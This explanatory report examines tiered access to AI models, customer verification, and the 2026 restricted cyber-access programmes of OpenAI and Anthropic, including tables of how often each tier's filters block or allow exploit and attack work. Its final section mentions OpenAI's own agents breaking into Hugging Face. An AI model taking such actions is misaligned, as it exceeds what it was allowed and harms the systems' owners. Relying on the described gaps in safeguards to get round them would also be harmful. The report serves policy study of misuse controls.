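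To get that help, the hospital applies for the middle tier. It proves that it is a registered hospital, names the four people and their roles, and states that they will test only machines the hospital owns. It also has to show that its security is decent, because anyone who stole one of the four logins would get the same permissions. The staff agree to a stricter login and more detailed logging, which may be a problem if their requests contain confidential information about the network. In return, the AI writes proof-of-concept exploits, small programs that test whether an attacker can use a flaw, so the team can find out which of the 60 are urgent. The AI still won't plan a complete attack on a named target, even the hospital itself.

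In the top tier it would do that too, and could run a full simulated break-in. The hospital is unlikely to qualify, because it might need independent security audits, experienced AI staff and perhaps background checks, which a small team can't easily provide. Instead it could hire a security firm that has top-tier access. The firm would run the simulated attack and give the hospital a list of weaknesses, and nobody at the hospital would use the unrestricted model.

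This access does not cover virology. The hospital's infectious disease laboratory would have to apply for that separately, with different evidence, such as a biosafety certificate. The hospital also has to report promptly if one of the four security staff leaves, because otherwise a former employee keeps a login that can be used to produce exploits.

### Person, purpose or capability

The hospital's application involves restrictions on people, purposes and capabilities, and designers disagree about which should do most of the work.

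Checking the person is convenient because one check covers many requests, but that check also covers requests unrelated to the person's reason for applying. For example, a security worker allowed to produce exploits could use one against a former employer.

The applicant's purpose is more relevant, but at the time of the application it is only a promise. The more specific the promise, the better a developer can check it later. Shevlane gives the example of a company that uses GPT-3 to build a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions. The company could do this by placing each user's question below a few sample exchanges, including a refusal to discuss politics. OpenAI could see those prompts, so in theory it would notice if the company made the chatbot more general than promised. The hospital's promise to test its own servers is similarly easy to compare with its requests. But a laboratory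 that promises to do "biosecurity research" could ask almost anything about dangerous viruses without breaking its promise.

Restricting a model's capabilities can prevent misuse even when users lie. If the virology module is off for a user, they can't get access to it by pretending to be a doctor. But this doesn't prevent misuse by people who have the module turned on.

It therefore seems sensible to switch dangerous abilities off by default, vet the people who ask for them, and require each applicant to state a purpose specific enough that it is clear when their requests don't fit it. This depends on being able to switch off one ability without damaging the others.

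### Can the capabilities be separated?

There are good reasons to doubt that restricted abilities can be separated cleanly from useful ones. Roland and colleagues concede that separation may be impossible by any method if the two overlap heavily. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) raises a similar doubt about removing harmful training data, because dangerous knowledge is often useful too.

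*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the overlap is built into how language models work. Harmless and hazardous projects use the same technical terms and sentence patterns, so a model represents them similarly in its early layers. Networks also store many more features than they have dimensions, so features have to share space. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) offers some practical evidence. Its method moves hazardous knowledge from a trained model into components that the developer can delete, but some of the knowledge stays behind, so the method needs a further clean-up step.

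A user might also put the missing knowledge into the prompt. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), an earlier experiment with removable knowledge in models of up to 254 million parameters, acknowledges that an attacker could supply dangerous information this way. A capable model without its virology module might still make good use of a pasted-in virology textbook.

These objections don't rule out tiers that separate one subject from another. Roland and colleagues have shown at a small scale that a developer can largely withhold virology while keeping a model's general ability. That would be enough for most users, who never need virology. But the researchers sorted their training data by subject and did not try to separate knowledge for making vaccines from knowledge for making weapons. A vaccine researcher who unlocks their virology module therefore gets all of it, and so does anyone else who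 passes the same check. Cybersecurity has the same difficulty, since a program that proves a flaw is real can also be the start of an attack.

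## What does customer verification establish?

An access tier protects only as well as the check that decides who gets in. A developer vetting a customer may want to know whether the person is real and is who they claim to be, whom they act for, whether they are qualified, or what they intend to do. A customer can pass one of these checks and fail another.

| What the developer wants to know | Usual evidence | What can still be wrong |
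|---|---|---|
| Is this a real person, and the one they claim to be? | Government ID, often matched with a selfie | People with genuine passports also commit crimes |
| Whom do they act for, and who owns the organisation? | Company registration, ownership records, proof of authority to sign | A shell company may hide the real owner |
| Are they qualified? | Certificates, a job at a recognised institution | Skill also helps people who mean harm |
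| What do they intend? | Stated purpose, past behaviour | The applicant may be lying or may change their mind |

Intention is the hardest thing for customer verification to establish, although it matters most. Suppose a virologist applies to use a model with its virology module switched on. She sends a passport, a letter from her university, a biosafety certificate and a paragraph about her vaccine project. The passport office, the university and the certifying body can confirm the documents from their records. There is no similar way to confirm what she plans to do, and even if she is honest today, she may change her mind next year.

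A customer's past behaviour is somewhat better evidence of her intentions than her written explanation. Years of published vaccine research are hard to fake, and the developer can check what she has previously asked its models. But a new customer has no past requests to check, and a patient attacker can build up a history of harmless ones.

A customer's professional qualifications make an innocent explanation for a request more likely, because most people who hold them use them for ordinary work. But they also show that the customer could act on the answer. A virologist with terrible intentions can probably carry out a laboratory protocol that may be beyond an amateur with the same intentions. Vetting by credentials should therefore make misuse rarer among the people it admits, but potentially worse when it happens.

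*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, recommends customer verification but classes validating customers' information as a "wicked problem", meaning an open-ended one with no clear test of success. It classes training a model to refuse harmful requests as a "tame" problem.

### Passports and passkeys

In April 2025, OpenAI began verifying organisations that use its programming interface. It said it was doing so because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now describes two checks. Business verification covers the organisation's legal name, address and activities, and whether the applicant has authority to act for it. It may also involve a tax or registration number and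 a search of official records. Identity verification requires an original government-issued photo ID and sometimes a selfie. Some products need both checks and others only one.

Anthropic introduced similar checks in April 2026, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may be asked to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine and safety checks. Both developers use the same outside company, Persona, and neither accepts student cards or employee badges as ID. The check can therefore show that an applicant is Maria Silva, but the developer needs other evidence that she works in a laboratory.

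OpenAI asks for more from individual security workers who want its models to refuse less. The programme for them, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check, know-your-customer checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company may also ask about the applicant's organisation, its security skills and the defensive work it plans to do. As described, the review therefore touches on all four questions. In *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for organisations, OpenAI warns that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

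Individuals in the programme must also log in with a hardware-backed passkey. A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The website stores the public key, and the user's device keeps the private key and uses it to sign a fresh challenge at each login. The user never types a secret that a fake website could capture. Many passkeys can be synced between devices, but OpenAI requires at least one that can't leave the physical security key that holds it. OpenAI checks signed information about the security key's model at registration.

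The requirement began on 1 September 2026, according to Yubico (2026), which makes such keys, although OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October to comply. Biometric Update's *Yubico touts proven security protection for OpenAI trusted access program* had reported an earlier deadline of 1 June for people using the most permissive models.

A passkey makes it likely that whoever logs in today holds the key that the verified user registered. It adds no information about the person, and it doesn't prevent misuse if the user lends someone the key or turns malicious.

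For organisations, OpenAI may vet the company instead of checking each employee's identity. The company's administrators then choose which staff get access. This is practical for a large security firm, but OpenAI has to trust the firm's judgement about its own people.

### Who owns the customer

A customer with a genuine passport and a registered company can still be a front for somebody else. Anthropic reported in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that firms from places where it doesn't offer its services, such as China, were getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. It responded by barring organisations controlled by owners in those places, wherever the organisations operate. The ban includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region.

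Anthropic's main argument is that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. Anthropic also worries that such companies will use Claude's answers to train rival models. The rule uses ownership as a proxy for what a customer could later be forced to do, and doesn't judge what the customer intends. Ownership is much easier to check than intent, but the rule also excludes a subsidiary that only wants Claude to translate its invoices.

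A company can indirectly control another while owning less than half of it. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a start-up in Berlin. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 36% of the start-up, below the 50% threshold. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the start-up. Anthropic's wording covers control in general and gives the 50% figure as one example, so the start-up would presumably be barred.

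Someone still has to discover that chain. Zimmerman explains in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* that shell companies can hold bank accounts and own property, often for legitimate reasons, and that some are impossible to trace to their real owners. According to its help page, Anthropic asks for a legal name, an address and a registration number to verify a business. These details identify the Berlin start-up but don't by themselves reveal the company at the top.

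### How well do customer checks work for banks?

Know-your-customer rules come from banking. Governments require banks to identify their customers, find out who really owns a corporate client, take more care with riskier customers and report suspicious transactions. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, sets the international standards. Banks have decades of experience with the kind of check that AI developers are now adopting.

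*No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) cites estimates that authorities intercept, seize or confiscate only 0.1% to 1.1% of illicit funds. The low figure comes from Ronald Pol, who, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), puts the amount intercepted at about $3 billion of $3 trillion a year, and the cost to banks and other businesses at over $300 billion. Interest.co.nz reports that the United Nations estimated 0.2% in 2011 and Europol estimated 1.1% for Europe in 2016.

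These percentages measure how much money the authorities take, not the share of criminals that banks turn away, so they depend on police and courts as well as banks. If a drug dealer gives up on opening an account and hides the cash instead, the check has been useful, but the interception rate doesn't rise. Fracassi and colleagues make the same point about deterrence.

The researchers also ran their own test, comparing countries under evaluation with countries still waiting for theirs. They could do this because FATF evaluates each country about once a decade on a schedule fixed in advance, and countries make most of their improvements around that time. Detected money laundering cases rose by 31%, but the researchers found no measurable effect on drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud over the next four years. They warn that crime data are noisy, that four years may be too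 short, and that better detection could mask a real fall in crime. Cross-border trade fell by 3.7%, while foreign direct investment rose by 8.1%.

In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) tested banks' vetting more directly. They set up a variety of shell companies and asked all the world's internationally connected banks to open accounts for them. Some of the companies posed a high risk of corruption or terrorist financing, some suggested tax evasion and others looked innocuous. In an early abstract, Nielson (2021) called banks "remarkably insensitive to risk" and attributed this to standard routines that staff follow whoever is applying. The published result was milder. According to a summary by Poliscidata, a political science website, banks did respond to risks linked to a customer's country, but the effects were small.

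Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter reviewed the research on anti-money-laundering laws and found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder, as described in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). Judge and Kashyap's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) also finds the system expensive and apparently far from effective, though it notes that efficacy is hard to measure. Part of the reason may be that governments have made banks police their own customers, and launderers are often profitable customers. Regulators have fined nearly every large US and West European bank over money laundering, and in many cases the board of directors was involved. Findley and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence against this explanation, because the prospect of more revenue did not easily sway the banks they contacted.

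AI developers have the same conflict of interest, since every customer they reject is lost revenue. They may also fall into the same routines. In the worked example of a million requests, vetting alone had to keep out more than 95% of attackers to beat the filter, and nothing in the banking research suggests that ordinary document checks come close. A developer's big advantage is that it can limit a dangerous capability to a few hundred or a few thousand customers and look at each one properly, while banks have to serve nearly everybody.

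Nazzari and Reuter found that reports from banks and casinos frequently help US investigators build cases against drug traffickers and people smugglers. This suggests that customer checks are more useful for catching criminals than for denying them access.

### The DNA precedent

Makers of synthetic DNA are a closer precedent in biology. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that these companies screen customers and have protocols to detect and refuse orders for known pathogens. They add that people who want hazardous biological materials must already justify the request and get authorisation, and they want AI companies to treat virologists the same way.

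The comparison is encouraging because it shows that a scientific industry can ask customers who they are without closing down. But a DNA maker's job is easier in some respects. It can compare the exact sequence in an order with sequences from known pathogens before it ships anything, and it ships a physical product to an address. An AI developer can't know in advance what customers will ask, and it delivers answers in seconds. If the customer check fails, the DNA maker still has a fairly well-defined check on the product, while the AI developer has only a filter that judges wording. Hendrycks and colleagues offer DNA screening as a model to follow, not as evidence of what share of malicious applicants a customer check would catch.

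### Checking who rents the computers

None of these checks applies to someone who downloads an open-weight model, because that person doesn't need an account with the developer. They do need a computer powerful enough to run the model, and many would rent one from a cloud provider. If the provider has to verify its customers, it will also check the people who rent its computers to run open-weight models.

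*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes customer verification in its proposals for a "Compute Pause Button", a system for halting the training of dangerously powerful AI. The proposals borrow partly from the rules on money laundering. First, a government or international body defines who may use large amounts of computing power. Cloud providers and chip sellers then check customers before a sale, which the paper compares to an employer withholding tax before paying wages. Afterwards, auditors search supply chains and usage logs for violations.

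That design is meant to catch huge training runs, and catching misuse of a finished model is much harder. One limit that regulatory proposals use is $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, the basic unit of computation, for a training run. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word. If someone rents chips to get 10 million tokens out of a model with 100 billion parameters, the total is about

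$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{7} = 2 \times 10^{18},$$

which is 5 million times below the limit. Ten million tokens is enough for a great many questions about viruses. To reach that user, a cloud provider would have to verify almost everyone who rents an AI chip, including students training toy models.

The cloud provider would also learn less than a developer that hosts its own model. It would know who rented the chips and for how long, but it would not normally see what users asked the model. Cloud verification can therefore establish who the customer is and perhaps who owns it, but almost nothing about its qualifications or purpose.

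Cloud companies already know something about their customers. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, identifies accounts and can log their activity. *Beyond Training* distinguishes this kind of identification from the full customer checks that regulators require of banks. A working payment method does not prove who is using an account. In 2024, the US government proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers, but it would not cover domestic customers with harmful plans.

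People who own their chips avoid cloud checks altogether. To cover them, Hendrycks and colleagues would require sellers of high-end AI chips to get a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. This makes sense for large shipments but would not help much with somebody running a small model on a gaming computer.

### What verification gains

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that verifying AI customers deters misuse, because attackers have to get past an identity check. They say it also lets developers revoke access for people caught trying to bypass the safeguards.

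The more convincing benefit of verification is that it makes revocation more effective. Banning an anonymous account achieves little if the user can open another one in two minutes. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, so someone who loses verified access can't use the same passport to verify again. People can get around this with false or borrowed identities, but obtaining them takes time and money. Revocation also depends on the developer noticing the misuse, and it comes too late if the first misuse is catastrophic.

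Customer verification probably deters people who fear prosecution, because anyone who uses their own passport knows that investigators could find them. It won't deter someone who expects to die in an attack or who is safe in a country that won't extradite them. Nobody seems to have measured how large the deterrent effect is for AI, and researchers still argue about its size in banking, where they have far more data.

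Traceability is the third benefit that advocates of these controls hope for, and the one the banking evidence supports best. It requires a record of what a person did as well as their name. *Beyond Training* reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google's standard period is 90 days. Investigators who arrive after six months may therefore be able to learn who a customer was but not what the customer asked.

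### What it costs

To verify someone, a company has to collect documents that identity thieves want. Anthropic tries to limit the risk by leaving ID images and selfies with Persona, although its staff can open the records when necessary, such as to review an appeal. It promises not to train models on the data or share it for marketing, but it will hand over data when the law requires. A breach would harm the people whose passports leaked and could also make verification less reliable. FinRegLab's *Innovations for Identity Proofing and Transaction Monitoring* (2024) notes that large data breaches have made it harder for banks to fight criminals.

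Customers also lose their anonymity, even if nobody breaches the system. A security researcher who wants to test software that their own government uses may reasonably not want their name attached to their questions. If ordinary medical questions also require verification, a doctor asking about a patient's embarrassing illness may feel the same way.

Anthropic's age check is less intrusive. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, an outside company, Yoti, checks the user's selfie or ID, deletes it immediately afterwards and tells Anthropic only whether the person passed. A developer could check credentials in a similar way and learn only that the applicant holds a biosafety certificate. But nobody can use deleted documents to trace a user, so this privacy reduces traceability. A reasonable compromise is to leave the documents with an outside company that opens them only for an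 appeal or a court order, provided that people trust that company and the courts.

Some honest people can't pass verification at all, which is also a problem in banking. In *How anti-corruption measures are shutting women out of banks*, de Koker and Nel de Koker describe identity documents as a major barrier for undocumented women in developing countries, and suggest that the requirements may be stricter than the crime risk these women pose justifies. Banks also sometimes cut ties with whole countries to avoid judging individuals, which has made it harder for South Sudan to get international finance, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog. AI developers have started to exclude people by place too. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and both OpenAI and Anthropic reject digital ID cards, even government-issued ones.

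Verification can also reject people who have the right documents. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, support told an applicant that there were no retries or appeals and that no further explanation was available. OpenAI now offers some applicants another attempt, but its support staff still can't override a decision or give details about it. The company has also removed some Daybreak users' access because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but didn't guarantee they would get their access back. Anthropic at least offers a form for people who have used up their attempts.

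How much these drawbacks matter depends on what an unverified person can still do. Someone who fails OpenAI's check keeps their existing access, which is enough for most users. An unverified biologist using Fable 5 is much worse off, because the ordinary version is nearly useless for professional biology. If passing a check becomes the only way to use AI in a profession, researchers who have no recognised institution, or whose ID Persona can't read, will be unable to use AI for their work. Excluding them would be justified to keep detailed help with pathogens away from attackers, but not to restrict basic explanations, such as what a protein is.

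## What have the restricted-access programmes of 2026 shown?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each began giving vetted customers models that refuse less, mostly for cybersecurity work. These models are largely agents. OpenAI said in February that its newest coding model could work on a complex task for hours or even days. The programmes therefore test controls on operators and provide no evidence about whether systems that remain tools would be safer.

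### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 5 February. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), safeguards against attackers had been getting in the way of defenders, who often make the same requests. Individuals could get fewer refusals by passing an automated identity check. Teams that wanted a more permissive model needed an invitation.

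In April OpenAI added higher tiers to the programme and said it was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Customers in the highest tiers could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests and can analyse compiled software without the source code. OpenAI first offered the model to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It was not yet offering it to US government agencies, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Two weeks later OpenAI was opening the programme to vetted offices at every level of government, Gold reported in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (2026).

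GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what each level permits. A user asks for a program that exploits a published flaw in web software. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a check for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but it won't run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber also builds a tool for running it against a live website. OpenAI said it had trained this first version mainly to be more permissive, not to be much more capable.

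In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the outer filters. Daybreak Red adds models trained to find flaws, write exploits and test security, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of how often each version completes advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

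| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary account | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because the model's training still led it to refuse them. GPT-5.5-Cyber would have refused more than two in five of them even from people who had passed the strictest vetting, and security researchers had complained about this. It isn't entirely clear what remains off limits. SiliconANGLE reported that customers can't use GPT-5.6-Cyber to look for weak points in production systems, but OpenAI's announcement gives such tests as an example of work the new model was meant to stop refusing.

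OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber days after delaying a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking abilities had reached a critical level in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI released Astra in September with its top cybersecurity risk rating, Critical. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* that by November the company was extending early Astra access through Daybreak Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers. GPT-6 Cyber, the version trained for security research, is also rated Critical. OpenAI released it on 5 November only to a select group within Daybreak Red, whose requests must by default come from approved networks. It planned to offer the model to all Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks.

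### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. On 7 April it announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of them could use the model to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws, and Anthropic provided up to $100 million in usage credits. Other organisations spent the next two months lobbying for access, according to Axios.

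In early June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that it selected organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them such an attack could affect over 100 million people. Each new member also had to meet security requirements before getting the model. IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ* reports that Anthropic declined to name the organisations or the countries, so outsiders can't tell how consistently it applied its selection rule.

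A week later Anthropic released its strongest model as Fable 5, a public version with filters, and Mythos 5, which went to partners who already had Mythos Preview. A US government directive soon interrupted access to both. In August, Anthropic let customers on its Enterprise plans use Mythos 5, but only inside Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and suggests repairs (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). This restricts use by purpose, since customers get the model's help with that job but can't give it others.

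On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had been giving security workers less restricted versions of weaker models. The new programme has three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes who can join them and reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten simulated cyber operations five times each under different permissions.

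| Access | Who qualifies | Work it permits | Attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Anyone | Code review, finding flaws in one's own code, repairing known ones | 50 of 50 |
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Also malware analysis, incident investigation and confirming flaws | 46 of 50 |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Also authorised break-in tests and simulated attacks | 0 of 50 |
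| Specialized | A few organisations that Anthropic reviews with the US government | Also tests of power grids, flight systems and the like | No figure |

Under Red Team access the model completed 34 of the 50 operations, and under Defense access it completed the four that the filters did not block. The tiers therefore seem to separate defensive from offensive work about as well as Anthropic intended, at least on the ten challenges Anthropic chose. But the filters blocked none of the operations under Red Team access, so the safety of multistage attack work in that tier depends heavily on admitting the right people and noticing if they misbehave. Anthropic still blocks some actions in that tier, such as deploying ransomware.

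Applicants for the Defense tier can expect an answer within a few days. The Red Team review may take weeks, but qualifying organisations get Defense access while they wait. Existing Glasswing members moved into the Specialized tier without a new review for the models they already used.

### Biology and Google

Anthropic also announced a Life Sciences Verification Program with Mythos 5.1, according to Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. By late November, vetted life scientists could apply to use the newer Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that this is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, with different safeguards. Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, so Fable's filters barely lowered its score, but a general benchmark is a poor measure of how they affect a virologist. Anthropic appears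 to have published no admission figures or research results for the biology programme, which is a pity, because biologists lost the most when it first released Fable 5.

Google gave vetted cyber defenders access first when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September, as Riley also notes. Three large developers have now used some form of restricted launch, but only two have documented tiers and results to compare.

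### Two philosophies that moved closer together

In April the two companies seemed to disagree about who should decide. Anthropic chose its partners, while OpenAI wrote that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could increasingly automate.

OpenAI mainly argued that attackers would not wait. Its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, said criminals can do real harm with mid-range models, as reported in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). If so, keeping the best models from most defenders weakens them without weakening attackers. Baker also told CNN that protection shouldn't be reserved for the biggest companies that can afford it.

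Anthropic argued that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of such a model. It expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months of June, and it wanted the most widely used software repaired first. But in the same post it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools.

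OpenAI and Anthropic already differed less in practice than the rhetoric suggested. In the same post that contained its objection to central decisions about access, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4-Cyber would start with a limited group, because more permissive models need tighter control. It followed its principle for the broad lower tier but made an exception for the top one. With GPT-6 Cyber, it was choosing a group from customers it had already approved. Anthropic moved the other way, from picking partners to accepting applications.

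By November the two programmes looked quite similar. Both had a broad defensive tier and a narrower one for simulated attacks, and both reserved the most dangerous access for a few users. They still differ, mostly in details. OpenAI accepts individuals into Daybreak Red, while Anthropic admits only organisations to its Red Team tier and reviews applicants for its top tier with the US government.

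This convergence is some evidence that neither extreme was workable. A developer that opens its most permissive model to anyone who shows a passport takes a large risk, and one that picks 50 organisations leaves out most of the people who need help. The convergence is weaker evidence that the middle position is correct, since the two companies compete for the same customers and can easily copy each other.

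### Flaws found, flaws repaired

Restricted access is meant to give defenders a head start, and they have found many flaws. By 22 May, Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as in version 148 with the weaker Claude Opus 4.6.

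By October, Anthropic's count of verified flaws found by partners between April and July had grown to at least 129,000, across all severities. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October, and that over 33,000 of the total were of high or critical severity. The partners' figure comes from only 33 organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026).

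Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. The programme has about 200 members, so this estimate seems to assume that the organisations that gave no figures found nearly as much as those that did. The ones that gave no figures may well have found less, since a company with impressive results has more reason to report them.

Far fewer flaws have been fixed than found. Punto Informatico reports over 9,300 patches, about 7% of the flaws if each patch fixed one. In open-source software, according to Anthropic's progress report, Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By the time of the report, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those and confirmed that 90.6% were real, though only 62.4% were as severe as the model had estimated. Maintainers had patched 75 of the estimated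 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had told them about.

Anthropic reports that high or critical flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average presumably covers only patched flaws. If so, it leaves out the 455 that were still open, and it will rise as maintainers get through the slower ones. Part of the delay was due to the programme being new, but some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had also asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

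An outside check about five months after the launch found little improvement. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's claims with the company's public ledger of flaws. Garrity has a commercial interest in the subject because his employer, VulnCheck, sells data on software flaws, but he used Anthropic's own records.

| Status of Anthropic's 26,153 open-source findings | Number |
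|---|---|
| Not yet in the ledger | 23,417 |
| In the ledger but apparently not yet reported to maintainers | 191 |
| Reported, with no confirmed repair | 2,096 |
| Withdrawn or duplicate | 247 |
| Fixed | 202 |

Garrity puts the share of all findings that were fixed at 0.8%. This is a somewhat unfair measure of repairs, because it includes flaws that nobody had reported to the maintainers. They had fixed the flaws in about 9% of the reports that were still valid. Garrity also found that Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws on its dashboard, more than twice the number in the ledger. Even 421 would be under 2% of all findings.

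He questions Anthropic's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings are real, since the ledger has more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. This is weak evidence, because withdrawing a bad report can take minutes and repairing a real flaw takes weeks, so withdrawals would appear in the ledger before fixes even if they were rare. His point about severity is better supported. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic's counts of serious flaws may therefore be too high wherever they rely on Claude's ratings.

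Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, is harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He considers it untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and he objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it while withholding details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but that doesn't excuse totals that don't add up. Some evidence counts against Schneier's view of the model's ability. According to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

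It is harder to tell how much defenders gained from restricted models in particular. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks through Claude Security. They were repairing their own code, so they didn't have to report flaws to volunteers and wait for fixes. Mozilla, which also repairs its own code, has shipped fixes for many of the 81 high-severity flaws found in Firefox during early work with GPT-6 Cyber. These cases suggest that repairs depend at least as much on who owns the code as on which model found the flaw. Giving a stronger model to more people who search other people's software may mainly add to the backlog of unfixed flaws.

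If Anthropic's forecast was right, other developers could have models as capable as Mythos Preview from December 2026. Defenders who found a flaw in May but have not repaired it by then will have gained little from the head start.

### What the companies have not counted

Neither company seems to have published how many applicants it rejected or how many customers lost access for misuse. OpenAI has admitted removing some Daybreak users by mistake, but it didn't say how many. Without such figures, nobody can tell whether vetting stops enough attackers to work better than a filter. Outsiders can't tell whether a programme that rejects nobody is attracting only honest applicants or failing to recognise dishonest ones.

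Independent testing has concentrated on the models rather than on how users are vetted. In April OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test its abilities and safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). The security lab Irregular tested GPT-6 Cyber and found it broadly comparable with Astra but better on long tasks, whereas OpenAI claims that it beats Astra on most cyber tasks. Good vetting matters more when a model is strong, but these tests don't show whether the vetting is good. Researchers could test that by applying under false identities, as Findley and colleagues did with banks.

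Some usage figures are also easy to mistake for results. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. That is a large amount of text, but it doesn't measure how many flaws NATO repaired or attacks it stopped.

### After the customer is admitted

An honest customer can still use a powerful agent badly. In *The waitlist is not the control*, Kale (2026) argues that a vendor's approval does not make a company ready to use such a system, and that the company needs its own guardrails. Kale is right, because a vetting team can confirm a bank's identity without learning whether its staff will give an agent access to the payments system.

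The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents supports this. In the August announcement, the company advised customers to run security agents in isolated environments, specify which systems they may touch and monitor their actions. It was also "strongly encouraging" customers to use a mode in which software reviews risky actions before they happen. These precautions are sensible, but customers decide whether to take them.

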